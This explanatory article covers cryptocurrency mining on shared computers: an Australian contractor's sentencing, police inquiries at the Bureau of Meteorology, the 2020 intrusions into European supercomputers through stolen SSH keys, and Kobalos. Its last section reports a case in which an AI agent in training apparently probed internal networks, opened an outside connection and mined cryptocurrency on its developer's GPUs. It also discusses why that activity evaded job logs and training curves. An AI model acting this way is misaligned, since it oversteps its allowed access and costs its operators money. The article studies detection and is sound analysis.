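iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* gives the fullest account of his sentencing. According to the magistrate, Erin Kennedy, Khoo installed and ran 2,903 command scripts (text files of instructions that a computer carries out in order) and a program called Claymore Dual Miner on two machines. In just over a month he mined A$9,422 worth of Monero and ether. He ran about 80 scripts a day, so he probably generated most of them automatically. He may have wanted many short jobs because schedulers can fit those into gaps between large ones, but this is a guess.

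| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | CSIRO hires Khoo, and he starts mining |
| February 2018 | CSIRO discovers the mining |
| March 2018 | Police search his home in Killara, Sydney, and he admits his guilt |
| 21 May 2019 | He is due in court on two computer-crime charges |
| 28 February 2020 | He pleads guilty to unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment |
| 18 September 2020 | The magistrate sentences him to 15 months, served in the community, with 300 hours of community service |

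Sources disagree about the date of the search. CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers*, which summarises a Sydney Morning Herald court report, puts the warrant in February 2018. The Australian Federal Police's *Government employee charged with using government IT systems to mine for cryptocurrency* (2019) gives "Tuesday, 5 March 2018", but that day was a Monday. The date fell on a Tuesday in 2019, but a search then would mean that the police had waited a year. March 2018 is still the best-supported date, because both the magistrate and a later police statement give it.

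### What the police meant by "impairment"

In their later statement, *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), the Australian Federal Police say they began investigating after CSIRO "detected a serious impairment of its infrastructure" and immediately reported it. The magistrate said that the mining had reduced the machines' performance and caused a "loss of productivity", but no permanent damage. Together these statements suggest that somebody at CSIRO looked into why the supercomputers had slowed down, and that the search led to Khoo.

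CSIRO's staff most likely noticed a slowdown first, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. "Impairment" is the legal term in the offence that Khoo had admitted by the time the police wrote their statement. The police may have used it to describe the mining's effect on the machines, whether or not staff first noticed a slowdown. The magistrate was describing the harm Khoo caused, which she had to weigh in sentencing him, not how CSIRO found him. CoinDesk's summary of the Herald's report gives only the month of the discovery, and CSIRO did not comment on the case to Information Age. None of these accounts identifies who noticed the mining or which record exposed Khoo.

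The accounting log could have exposed him even without a slowdown. If his scripts went through the scheduler, the log would have recorded about 80 jobs a day from a man whose job was archiving data, and anyone who sorted the month's usage by user might have wondered why. At least one person at CSIRO regularly checked usage. In *Sidebar 6* (Bell, 2021), a memoir of his decades in CSIRO computing, Robert Bell describes managing the agency's share of Australia's national supercomputers from 2014. During each quarter he moved computing time from dormant projects to those running ahead of their allocation. But those machines were not CSIRO's own, and Bell was trying to avoid waste, not catch intruders.

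If Khoo started the miner outside the scheduler, the nodes would have been busy with no job to account for the load. Nitin Madhok, an administrator at Clemson University in South Carolina, caught miners this way. He told the education-technology site EdScoop, for *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*, that he had noticed several nodes at full load although no students, faculty or researchers were using them.

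The public accounts also don't describe any attempt by Khoo to conceal the mining. In 2019 the police alleged that he had abused his position to "manipulate programs", which could mean that he hid the miner inside legitimate software, but could equally be a loose description of the scripts.

### Why slow jobs bring complaints

A miner is likely to draw complaints quickly if he slows other users' programs, but less likely to if the scheduler gives him his own nodes. In that case, other programs run as fast as before but wait longer to start. Waiting times already vary from day to day, so a longer queue doesn't point to anyone in particular.

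Sharing a node is different because the miner competes directly with the programs already running there. The chemist's simulation, for example, normally takes twelve hours on four nodes. If a miner takes half the processor time on one node, the whole simulation runs at half speed, because the nodes exchange results at every step and the other three have to wait for the slow one. She asked the scheduler for 14 hours to be safe, so it stops her job after 14 hours with only seven hours' worth of work done, and she loses whatever the program has not yet saved to disk. The job still uses up 4 × 48 × 14 = 2,688 of her project's core-hours. A simulation on a hundred nodes would slow down just as much from a miner on one of them.

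She will probably complain, because she has run similar simulations before and knows how long they take. Her complaint comes with a job number, which the administrator can look up in the accounting log to see which nodes the job used and when. The administrator can then log in to those nodes and list the programs running on them.

Most complaints about slow jobs have innocent causes, though. Bell describes over-commitment, in which the scheduler assigns more work to a node than it has processors for, so that new jobs can use small amounts of idle time. These jobs run slowly at first and reach full speed only towards the end. Large jobs that needed several nodes were exempt. Support staff who know this will suspect the scheduler or the user's own program before a miner.

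CSIRO also had its own tools for measuring slowness. At about 11 every night, Bell's software timed how long several storage systems took to create and delete about 10,000 nested directories. The times varied a lot from day to day because other people were using the machines. This test would probably have missed Khoo, since mining hardly uses the disks. Bell's scripts for tracking the progress of individual jobs would have had a better chance of detecting him. Bell had also built a status page, known as the traffic lights, which showed users which services were working and had notes on recent downtime or slowness. If several users reported slow jobs in the same week, staff could tell that the machine was at fault rather than one person's program. Bell does not mention Khoo, and it is not known whether any of these tools helped to find him.

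### Twelve cents on the dollar

CSIRO put the cost of the lost capacity at A$76,668, including hardware and software. Khoo made A$9,422, or about 12 cents for each dollar of computing, which was roughly twice the NSF researcher's return in 2014. His choice of coins may explain part of the difference, since special-purpose chips had less of an advantage in mining ether and Monero than in mining bitcoin. But the two institutions may have counted their costs differently, and both returns depend on the coin prices that investigators used.

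The sum is large for a month's mining by one person. Reports of the case do not name the two supercomputers, but Claymore's program was designed for graphics processors, and CSIRO's timeline of its computing history lists a new graphics-processor cluster, Bracewell, from 2017. According to *New Supercomputer Brings Deep Learning Capabilities to CSIRO* (Feldman, 2017), Bracewell cost $4 million and had 114 servers with four graphics processors each. If CSIRO expected to use it for four years, the purchase price is about $2,700 a day, and A$76,668 would pay for the whole cluster for four weeks, or somewhat less with electricity and staff included. Either Khoo occupied a large part of the machines, or CSIRO's figure covers more than the computing time his scripts used.

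Mining only takes capacity from other users if they would have used it. Bell, who once helped run a CSIRO supercomputer at 98.5 per cent of its processor capacity, complains that some centres still leave their machines idle much of the time. If Khoo had mined only on idle nodes, the cost would have been little more than the electricity. But the magistrate found that the mining lowered productivity, and research computing is generally scarce in Australia, at least today. The two national supercomputing centres recently told a parliamentary inquiry that demand was about three times capacity, according to Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced*.

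The police listed pulsar analysis, medical research and climate modelling among the work that Khoo displaced. According to iTnews, the Royal Australian Navy and the Victor Chang Cardiac Research Institute also used the two machines. The navy's connection probably goes back to Bluelink, a forecasting system it developed with CSIRO and the Bureau of Meteorology. Users like these make it harder for a miner to go unnoticed, because a forecaster whose results arrive too late to use has to report the delay, while a student may blame a slow job on his own code.

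The loss of performance also helped the prosecution. Like the NSF researcher, Khoo had a valid account, but this was no defence because the Australian charge concerned his changes to the machines and the resulting impairment. The offence carries up to ten years in prison. Kennedy called his conduct on such a complex system "reckless" but took into account his remorse and early confession.

### The Bureau of Meteorology

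Police searched the Bureau's headquarters on 28 February 2018, probably about a week before the search of Khoo's home. The ABC, the national broadcaster, broke the story, citing unnamed people who knew about the raid. According to its report, reprinted by The New Daily as *Weather bureau staff investigated over cryptocurrency operation* (2018), these people said that officers questioned two IT employees while the rest of the IT team waited in a conference room, and that at least one of the two later went on leave. In iTnews' *BoM IT staffers questioned by police over cryptocurrency mining* (2018), police confirmed the warrant and said that they had laid no charges and were still investigating. The Bureau declined to comment on a police matter.

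It is unclear which computers the two were suspected of using. The ABC referred to the Bureau's "powerful computers", and the police gave no details. The Bureau owned a Cray XC40 supercomputer with a peak speed of 1.6 petaflops. *BoM staff questioned over crypto mining* (Bushell-Embling, 2018) said the investigation concerned the Bureau's supercomputers, while Gizmodo Australia reported that the two had not used the Cray. No official statement supports either account. IT departments also run many ordinary servers, and in the Sarov case the press described what were probably ordinary servers as a supercomputer.

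The only official information about the discovery came from the Bureau's director, Andrew Johnson, at a Senate hearing later in 2018. According to SBS News' *Weather bureau hit by two Bitcoin scams*, he said the investigation had been under way for a considerable time before the police acted in February. Somebody must therefore have become suspicious well before the raid, perhaps in 2017. Johnson's remark does not make clear whether the Bureau or the police ran the early investigation, or whether the mining continued during it. The investigation may have been slow because investigators let the suspect carry on while they collected evidence, as they sometimes do. Staff may instead have found a mining program quickly but struggled to prove who had installed it, since IT employees often share administrator accounts.

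Johnson could not tell the senators how the investigation was progressing. After Khoo was sentenced in September 2020, Information Age revisited earlier cases but reported only that police had investigated the two employees. There is no record of any charge, conviction or disciplinary decision, or of any finding that they had mined cryptocurrency.

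## The intrusions into European academic supercomputers in 2020

In the week of 11 May 2020, about a dozen academic supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland closed to users because intruders had logged in with stolen credentials. They were outsiders, unlike the suspects in the American, Russian and Australian cases, who already had an account or a job at the institution. The intruders moved from one centre to the next through the accounts of researchers who used both centres.

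Intruders mined cryptocurrency on some of the machines they hijacked, and the press soon described the attacks as a mining campaign. But the British operators, who have published the most about how they found the intruders, have not reported finding any mining software. They learned of the break-in from other centres rather than from unusual load.

### Which machines closed

The operators of ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, blocked user access on Monday 11 May. On the same day, bwHPC, which coordinates research computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, announced that a security incident had made five of its clusters unavailable. Most of the dates below come from a BleepingComputer report that The Cyber Post republished.

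| Closure announced | Machines | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | ARCHER, Edinburgh | Intrusion on the login nodes |
| 11 May | Five bwHPC clusters, including two in Karlsruhe and one each in Stuttgart and Tübingen | Security incident |
| 13 May | Balena, Bath | Staff believed intruders had taken control |
| 14 May | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Munich; three systems at Jülich | Security incident |
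| By 16 May | Taurus, Dresden | "Security issue" |
| 16 May | Swiss national centre, CSCS | Malicious activity |

Some machines went down before their operators announced it. Late on 13 May, Steffen (2020) wrote to a mailing list at RWTH Aachen University with links to status pages in Edinburgh, Stuttgart, Mainz and Munich, and cited a blog that reported Jülich was also unreachable. He asked which security hole the attackers had used and whether Aachen's own cluster was affected. Two days later, Wittpoth-Richter, Kaminski and Baur (2020) announced in *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* that Aachen was taking precautions and monitoring its systems more closely.

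Counts of the victims vary, partly because machines that were shut down had not necessarily been hacked. The BBC reported in *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining* that a dozen or more machines had shut down. Patrick Beuth, a journalist at Der Spiegel, counted at least 11 that intruders had compromised, according to Security Boulevard's *11-Plus Supercomputers Hacked With Cryptominers* (2020). Isambard, a regional British machine, belongs only in the first count. Its operators took it offline but found no evidence of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020), the minutes of a 26 May meeting of British research-computing staff.

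Beuth reported that users, apparently those of the NEMO cluster in Freiburg, received emails about seven attacks, the first on 9 January. If the report is right, the intrusions began four months before the first public closure, in May.

### How a stolen key opens the next machine

Researchers tend to use several supercomputers. According to Davenport, they usually start on their own university's machine and move up to regional and national ones, and the heaviest users and their students get accounts on as many as they can. Suppose the chemist from the earlier example has accounts on Bath's Balena and on ARCHER and often copies results between them. To avoid typing a password each time, she keeps an SSH key on Balena that lets her into ARCHER.

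When a researcher at Bath uses SSH, it keeps a list of the machines she has connected to, so that it can warn her if another machine impersonates one of them. A second file, which she may have written to save typing, can record her account name and the right key for each machine. Davenport calls these two files "the answer to a villain's prayer". An intruder who gets into her account on Balena finds a key and a list of machines to try it on. He can then log in to ARCHER under her name without guessing a password, and the address he connects from looks right because she works at Bath.

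An intruder with administrator rights can read every user's keys, not just those in the account he stole. Suppose each of Balena's 400 users has a 1 per cent chance of keeping an unprotected key there that opens another supercomputer. A single stolen account would then have a 1 per cent chance of providing such a key. Administrator rights would expose four on average, and the chance of finding none would be 0.99^400, or less than 2 per cent.

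A passphrase on the key would help, because a copied key file is useless without it. But the standard program for making keys accepts an empty passphrase. Security Boulevard quoted an administrator who complained that many online guides, including one from the software company Red Hat, recommended leaving it empty. An anonymous poster on the forum Slashdot, who said he was an administrator at a British centre, blamed users with unprotected keys. He said he had revoked all the keys on his system. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reproduces his post.

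The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, wrote in mid-May that nobody fully understood how the attackers had stolen the credentials. Some victims, but not all, had found tampered SSH programs on their machines, according to passages quoted in Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks*. Such a program can record a passphrase as the user types it, so even careful users could have had their keys stolen.

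Several centres therefore replaced everyone's credentials. ARCHER also began to require both a key and a password. The 28 people at the British staff meeting discussed requiring a second factor as well, such as a one-time code at each login. Some wondered whether this was overkill, since automated workflows and large data transfers depend on reconnecting without a person present. The arguments in favour were that a second factor stops an intruder from moving between systems on which the same researchers have accounts, and that American centres already used it widely.

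### The warning that reached Edinburgh

ARCHER's operators learned of the intrusion from Cray/HPE, the machine's manufacturer, according to their report to their funders, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). Cray/HPE staff had recognised a "footprint" of an exploit that another site had warned them about. Davenport identifies that site as the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, whose warning passed from Cray in Germany to Cray in the UK and then to ARCHER.

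The two accounts are consistent, and the first comes from people who handled the incident. Neither explains how Jülich found its own intruder, which is the most important gap because that discovery led to the British detections. It is also odd that two publicly funded research centres with many users in common learned of a shared intruder through a supercomputer vendor's support staff.

A footprint of this kind is an indicator of compromise, a trace that shows an intruder has been on a system. It makes detection much easier, because an administrator who knows what file to look for can check the whole machine in one pass. Without such a trace, a search of ARCHER's 4,920 nodes for an unknown intruder, who may have altered the logs, would have no clear stopping point.

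ARCHER stayed closed to users from 11 to 21 May. Jobs already running or queued carried on, which may be why utilisation was still 80 per cent in May, compared with 83 per cent in April. During the closure, staff restored the local file systems to their state before the break-in, scanned the others for compromised files and changed the administrators' credentials.

According to a statement quoted in ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware*, the intrusion affected "a small number of user accounts", but every user had to set a new password and upload a new key. User requests through the self-service system rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

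### Twelve days at Bath

James Davenport, a mathematician and computer scientist, led the response at the University of Bath. His timeline is the most detailed public record of how any of the centres handled the intrusion. The university had no incident plan for its supercomputer. Because of the pandemic, it had no IT staff on campus, and its first online exams were due to begin on Monday 18 May.

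Bath's first warning came at 23:23 on 11 May, when the manager of its supercomputer forwarded the system administrator an email with the subject "Issues with ARCHER and (potentially) Cirrus". Davenport notes that the subject line was weak. It named two machines in Edinburgh and did not suggest that Bath had a problem. The manager, who was on paternity leave, received the email only because Bath's connection with Isambard had put him in a working group for the national and regional machines.

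The first recorded response at Bath came fourteen hours later, at 13:36 on Tuesday, when the system administrator, the IT security manager and the research software engineer opened a shared chat and asked Davenport to take charge. About an hour later he passed on a message from a second mailing list about what looked like a coordinated attack on centres across the UK. By 16:16 the security manager had established that one account had onward access to Balena, and had notified the incident response team that serves British universities. Davenport does not describe how the security manager found the account. The security manager probably compared the names of accounts that intruders had used elsewhere with Balena's list of users, which takes minutes once the names are known.

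At 18:04 the administrator saw no sign that the intruder had gained administrator rights, but he still wanted to block outgoing connections from Balena. Davenport agreed three minutes later. The block mainly protected other centres by stopping the intruder from reaching them through Balena. It would also have cut any miner off from its pool. At 23:01 Davenport approved a report to the incident response team that intruders had accessed both Balena and the university's general Linux service. Within a day of the first email, Bath had accepted that someone had got in, but not yet that the intruder had taken control.

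At 14:40 on Wednesday, the administrator concluded that the intruders had compromised Balena. The timeline does not include what convinced him. The security manager agreed at 15:07, and at 15:27, 40 hours after the first email, the administrator told users that the system was offline.

The obvious candidate is a list of telltale files, but the research software engineer did not report receiving one by email until 23:58 that night. The same details had apparently been posted the day before on a Slack channel for research software engineers, where the administrator could have seen them.

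The list contained two files. One, ".fonts", gave the intruder administrator rights, and the other, ".low", was probably a toolkit for altering logs. Intruders usually placed both in the directory for font settings, where few administrators would look. The email also gave a checksum (a hash of the contents) for each file.

Davenport told his team not to bother with the checksums, because nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a file called ".fonts" that runs with administrator rights. Tillmann Werner, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, found that the intruders compiled the programs separately on each victim's machine. The checksums could therefore differ between sites, and a site that searched only for the published ones could have missed an intrusion. A search by file name would also fail if the intruders chose another name. Werner published search rules that look for short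 fragments of the code instead.

Passwords were a harder problem, because at Bath a single password opened a user's email, wifi, office software and exams. Standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 users change theirs, but on Friday, three days before the exams, Davenport decided to require this only of people who had used Balena during the attack. The team dated the attack to 3 to 15 May. If the start date is right, the intruders were active on Balena for eight days before the first warning arrived, without anyone at Bath noticing.

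Balena reopened at 15:19 on Friday 22 May. The team still did not know how the intruders had gained administrator rights, so it could not be sure that the updated system kept them out. Balena lost about 650,000 core-hours to the closure, worth roughly $32,000 at the five cents per core-hour assumed earlier for the American case.

### Warnings that went astray

At 9:37 on Wednesday, Davenport learned that an email his team had sent about the incident had not arrived, and that the mail system was marking all such emails as spam. He does not say why, but messages about an attack tend to contain suspicious addresses and file names, which could trigger a filter.

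Other warnings stayed within small groups. Davenport complains that the staff of the regional machines "kept stuff to themselves", and that universities without a connection to that group were much worse off than Bath. He counts about six regional machines and about 40 university ones in the UK, so most centres depended on somebody passing the news along. Even Bath's IT security manager was not on the list for a message from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, and Davenport had to forward it to him.

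The university's leaders were informed just as poorly. The news got no further than the director of the IT department, and the head of the university was "pretty angry". On 19 May, six days after the shutdown, the pro-vice-chancellor for research asked for an update because of a rumour. On 14 May, the deputy director had approved an announcement only after removing its reference to SSH keys. If this left users unaware that their keys were at risk, they had no reason to replace those keys on other machines.

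Informal channels were sometimes faster than official ones. The anonymous Slashdot post of 13 May listed two IP addresses that the intruders were connecting from. According to Cado Security, EGI's security team published the same two on 15 May. An administrator who read Slashdot could therefore have searched the login records for them two days before the official notice.

SecurityWeek reported that CSCS, the Swiss centre, told users it had detected malicious activity related to the attacks. The announcement came on 16 May, the day after EGI's notice, so the Swiss staff may well have known what to look for.

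### What the European notice describes

EGI's security team described two incidents in a notice titled "Academic data centers abused for crypto currency mining". SecurityWeek quotes the notice as saying that they "may or may not be correlated". Accounts of the notice differ on whether both involved mining. *APT trends report Q2 2020* (2020), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes both as being for "CPU mining purposes". Infosecurity Magazine and The Cyber Post also reported that both involved mining. Duo, which sells login security, distinguished two sets of attacks, one that installed mining software and one that only installed a backdoor, a hidden way back into the machine.

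The technical details support Duo's account. In Cado Security's summary, the machines in the first incident connected to a cryptocurrency pool server, while the second incident involved the "fonts" and "low" files and logins from three networks in Poland and China. Apart from one passage in Cado Security's analysis, no account of the second incident mentions a mining program or a pool. That passage assigns the pool server to the second incident, but this looks like a slip, since it contradicts the rest of the analysis. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the notice introduced both incidents in similar terms but gave evidence of mining for only one. In a statement updated on 20 May, EGI (2020) wrote more cautiously that mining malware had affected the targeted machines "in some instances". It added that there was no evidence so far that its own federation's data centres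 had been affected.

In the mining incident, the attackers used hijacked machines in four roles, which CloudSEK's *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020) lists from the notice. Mining hosts did the computation to mine Monero, and mining proxies connected those hosts to the mining server. SOCKS proxies relayed the attackers' own connections, and tunnel hosts carried traffic between networks. The attackers usually reached the SOCKS proxies through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, or through other hijacked machines.

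The proxies hid the connection to the mining pool. A proxy at another university would have been especially good cover, because academic computers contact each other all day. The pool server was not public, so its address would not have matched a list of known pools. Cado Security thought the attackers probably ran it themselves. However, each relay also increases the attackers' risk of discovery, because it is another machine whose administrators might notice something and whose records lead to the others.

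The attackers also used a hidden component in the operating system to conceal their activity. At least one of the miners ran only at night, when the Sarov employees had also done most of their mining. On a busy supercomputer, running at night would have made little difference to a monitoring program, but few users would have been awake to report slow jobs.

That miner was discovered anyway, but who found it and how has not been made public. There is also no figure for the coins mined or the computing time lost, although investigators calculated such figures in the American and Australian cases.

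### Was it mining?

The mining explanation reached the technical press on the evening of Saturday 16 May, in ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. The explanation is based on EGI's notice and an analysis Cado Security published the same day. The evidence is strong for the first incident, because victims found mining software and the mining pool's server was still online when Cado checked.

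The company also connected the two incidents. Both involved logins from the same compromised machine at a university in Kraków. The pool server also had the same self-signed certificate (a digital identity document created by its owner) as eight other servers. One of these was a Chinese server involved in both incidents, and another belonged to a supercomputer cluster at an American university. The shared login machine is weak evidence of a single group, because two intruders can break into the same poorly defended computer. The certificate is better evidence, since it suggests that somebody set up the servers in the same way.

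Cado Security concluded that, if EGI's report of mining was true, the attackers were more likely to be criminals seeking money than spies. Its conclusion therefore partly repeats EGI's.

The evidence suggests that the British intrusions were part of the second incident. The two addresses in the Slashdot post are among those EGI listed for that incident. The checksum for the file ".low" in the email that reached Bath also matches one in Cado Security's list of samples from the second incident. No operator of a British machine has reported mining.

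The University of Edinburgh stated that media reports linking the ARCHER incident to mining "are incorrect". The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) includes the statement and a correction dated 21 May. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still presented mining as the purpose of the British, German and Swiss attacks on 29 May. Beuth wrote of the machines in general that there was speculation about mining "but no proof". Security Boulevard quoted him but presented the mining as fact in its headline.

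Davenport writes that he and others are unconvinced by the mining explanation and that it "might well be camouflage". The idea has some merit, because an administrator who finds a miner may assume the motive was money, delete the program, reset the passwords and not look for another purpose. At Bath the intruders seem to have had about ten days, from 3 to 13 May, and the team found "preparatory work" but no miner. An intruder who wants money loses income every day he waits, and the CSIRO contractor began mining almost as soon as he was hired.

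If the mining had been a decoy, the intruders would have wanted somebody to find it, but the miners in the first incident took considerable trouble to stay hidden. They also ran a private pool and a chain of proxies, which is a lot of work for a false trail. The intruders may not have mined at Bath because they wanted to collect more machines first, or because they needed Balena only as a route to other systems. Davenport offers no evidence of another purpose, and his remark is best read as a warning that the press had settled on a motive too early. The evidence supports only the conclusion that somebody mined on some of the hijacked machines. The purpose of the attacks on the British ones is unknown.

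Some reporters suggested that the attackers were after research on COVID-19, since ARCHER had recently gained a tool for modelling the pandemic. There is less evidence for this than for mining. Beuth thought it very unlikely, and Edinburgh found no sign that the incident had affected research or personal data. Bath had no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything, though its policy was to keep sensitive data off the machine.

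### Kobalos and the missing culprit

In February 2021 the Slovak security company ESET published *Kobalos*, an analysis of a different piece of malware that had infected large supercomputing clusters. The malware was a small backdoor for Linux and similar systems that let its operators access a machine's files and run commands. On most infected systems the operators had also replaced the SSH program with a version that recorded users' credentials. ESET's researchers found a way to identify some infected machines remotely, scanned the internet for them and notified the owners. Most victims therefore seem to have learned of the infection from ESET's email, much as ARCHER had learned of its own from a supplier.

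ESET called the Kobalos attacks and the 2020 intrusions "perhaps unrelated". Security staff at the European physics laboratory CERN and other organisations told ESET that Kobalos was in use before those intrusions. The techniques differed, and nobody could connect Kobalos with mining malware. Kobalos does not mine cryptocurrency or do any other heavy computing, as Data Center Dynamics' *Security researchers discover malware targeting supercomputers* also reports. Its operators' aims are unknown, because administrators found nothing else on the machines except the credential stealer, and nobody recorded the operators at work.

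The discovery bears on the camouflage question. Somebody had broken into academic supercomputers and stolen SSH credentials, apparently for a purpose other than mining, so an intrusion of that kind without a miner is less strange than it might seem. The discovery also shows how long such an intruder can remain unnoticed when he uses almost no computing time, whereas mining requires a great deal.

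Nobody has publicly attributed the 2020 attacks. The logins came from machines on Polish and Chinese networks, and the Slashdot post hinted that China was responsible. But those machines had probably been compromised themselves, so their location is weak evidence of who was using them. Kaspersky suspected that the ARCHER intrusion and EGI's two incidents were related, but could not establish this with much certainty and named no group.

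In October 2020 ARCHER's operators wrote in EPCC's *SP Report 3Q2020* (2020) that they had finished analysing the incident's root causes. In June 2026 Davenport wrote that people without access to classified information still did not know what the hack was, so either the analysis did not identify the flaw that the intruders had used or its findings were not widely shared.

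## An AI agent that mined on its developer's training servers

At the end of 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported cryptocurrency mining on the servers where it trained AI models. The team first suspected an intruder, but traced the mining to an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer and reading the results. The servers were part of a company's cloud rather than a university or laboratory supercomputer, but the case is comparable to the others because the unauthorized work ran inside a job that the owner had started.

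*Let It Flow* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a long technical paper about training a model called ROME, describes the incident in two paragraphs. They posted the paper on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The press reported the incident only in March 2026, after the passage had attracted attention on the social network X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

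### Why an agent in training had tools and graphics processors

ROME has 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers wanted it to do practical software work, such as finding a fault in a program, fixing it and checking that the fix works. They first trained it on code and on records of stronger models doing such tasks. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training software adjusts it to favor the choices that led to success.

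The agent practised on tasks that each consisted of a written instruction, a computing environment with the necessary software, and automatic tests of the result. The developers started with about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. The agent attempted them in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to stop its commands from affecting anything outside. There it could run programs, edit files and read error messages, and the system recorded each attempt, or episode.

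Software work often needs the internet too, since building a program usually means downloading the components it depends on. Wang and colleagues say they discarded tasks that relied on outside services with usage limits, which suggests at least some sandboxes had internet access.

The model runs on graphics processors. Heavy use is normal during reinforcement learning, when some processors compute the agent's next step while others update the model. Graphics processors can also mine some coins efficiently, but in their account of the incident, the developers do not explain how commands from a sandbox came to use the processors.

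### From a firewall alert to the agent's records

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others for traffic that resembled mining. The team assumed that an outsider had broken in or that someone had misconfigured the rules for outbound traffic.

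The violations recurred intermittently across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. One possible reason is that each sandbox is temporary. If the system closes a sandbox at the end of an attempt, any mining program inside it normally stops too.

The team then compared the alert times with its telemetry and training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to its logs, the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The team reported that the agent probed internal systems, opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although it had not been asked to do any of this and no task required it.

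A match in timing between firewall alerts and agent activity is weaker evidence when the servers are busier. Suppose the firewall raises ten alerts about a server on which agents run code 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fall within those periods by coincidence is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the match would be weak evidence. If all ten fall within a few episodes that take up 2 per cent of the time, coincidence is practically impossible, provided that the investigators chose the episodes for what the agent did in them and not because of the alerts. Wang and colleagues describe a match with specific episodes, which is the more convincing kind, but they do not give the number of alerts or explain how they selected the episodes.

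Explaining the traffic took both sets of records. The firewall showed which server had sent it but not why. The training records contained the agent's commands, but nobody had a reason to search them for mining until the alerts gave them times to check. The alerts at Alibaba reached people who could look up what the agent had been doing at those times, whereas at Bath, the staff who held comparable records worked in separate branches of the university.

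### Mining without a job of its own

Alibaba Cloud tells its customers to suspect mining if processor use repeatedly or continuously exceeds 80 per cent, if services slow down, or if they receive an alert about contact with a mining pool. High processor use is of little use as a sign on a server that trains AI models, as on a busy supercomputer, because legitimate work also keeps the processors busy.

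On a supercomputer, an administrator could find most miners' jobs in the accounting log. But ROME mined within a training run that its developers had submitted themselves, on servers reserved for that run, so a job log would have shown no separate mining job. A project leader is normally well placed to question unexplained computing hours, but these hours belonged to a run the leader had approved.

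The team first learned of the mining from its security systems, not from the training curves, the graphs that developers use to follow a model's progress. This is unsurprising if the curves plot success against the number of training steps. A miner that took a tenth of the graphics processor capacity throughout would stretch a nine-day run to ten days, but the curve would look the same. To notice the delay, somebody would have to compare the time taken with the time expected, which is hard to predict because the agent's attempts vary in length. Live Science reports that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage", which seems to be a misreading of this point, since the mining happened during training and the firewall detected it first.

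### What the developers changed

According to the paper, the team collected the logs and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of limits set by people, and behaviour that makes it hard for people to understand and check what an agent does, such as hiding secondary aims or manipulating logs. These categories are general, and Wang and colleagues do not report that the agent tried to conceal the mining.

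The team then built training data from risky situations. A separate system inserted hazards into ordinary tasks, which it could do through the instructions, the project's files or the tools. For example, it could steer an agent that was editing code towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team produced example solutions to these tasks that avoided the unsafe step, and used those solutions in later training.

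Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers had added tighter restrictions, and Live Science repeated this. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that ROME "was stopped". The paper's account of the incident describes changes to the training data, but mentions no new limits on the sandboxes or the network and no interrupted run. The developers may have added such limits without writing about them, since leaving the outbound connection open would have been careless.

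It is also unclear whether the new training data worked. The paper's evaluation measures how well ROME uses tools, handles general tasks and works at a command line, but not how often it behaves unsafely.

### How strong the evidence is

The developers had little to gain from inventing the story. They admit that their sandbox failed and that the mining created "clear legal and reputational exposure", and a company seeking publicity is unlikely to have put the story in the middle of a technical paper. But they did not publish the agent's commands or the alerts, or report which coin it mined, how much it mined, how many graphics processors it used, how long it ran or what it cost. They say only that the mining inflated operating costs, which could mean a few dollars or many thousands.

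In a discussion on the forum LessWrong started by the pseudonymous user sfv, a commenter suggested that the agent might instead have installed a malicious software package, and that an outside attacker might have done the rest. The commenter pointed out that a remote-access connection is almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an attacker who wants to get in.

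The match in time doesn't show whether the agent started the miner itself or installed a malicious package that did, because the package would also start running when the agent installed it. The logs could show which happened, but the developers write only that the agent initiated the steps "that led to these network actions", which could describe either. The payment address would be better evidence. Anyone who joins a mining pool has to provide an address for receiving the coins, so the mining program's settings should contain one. An address belonging to a known criminal group would make a malicious package more likely, while one that the agent had made up or copied from a tutorial would make the developers' account more likely. Wang and colleagues do not mention an address or identify the outside computer.

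In March 2026 a statement attributed to Alibaba appeared on X with another version of events. It said the model had been asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and had simulated a miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". It also said that monitoring caught this immediately and that nothing outside the sandbox was affected.

This would explain why an agent thought of mining, since mining is a common cause of unexplained processor load. But it is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the violations recurred over several runs, crossed the sandbox's boundary and at first looked like an outside attack. The statement may describe only one of several episodes, or it may understate the incident. The paper is the better source because it was written before the press took an interest, but it is not conclusive.

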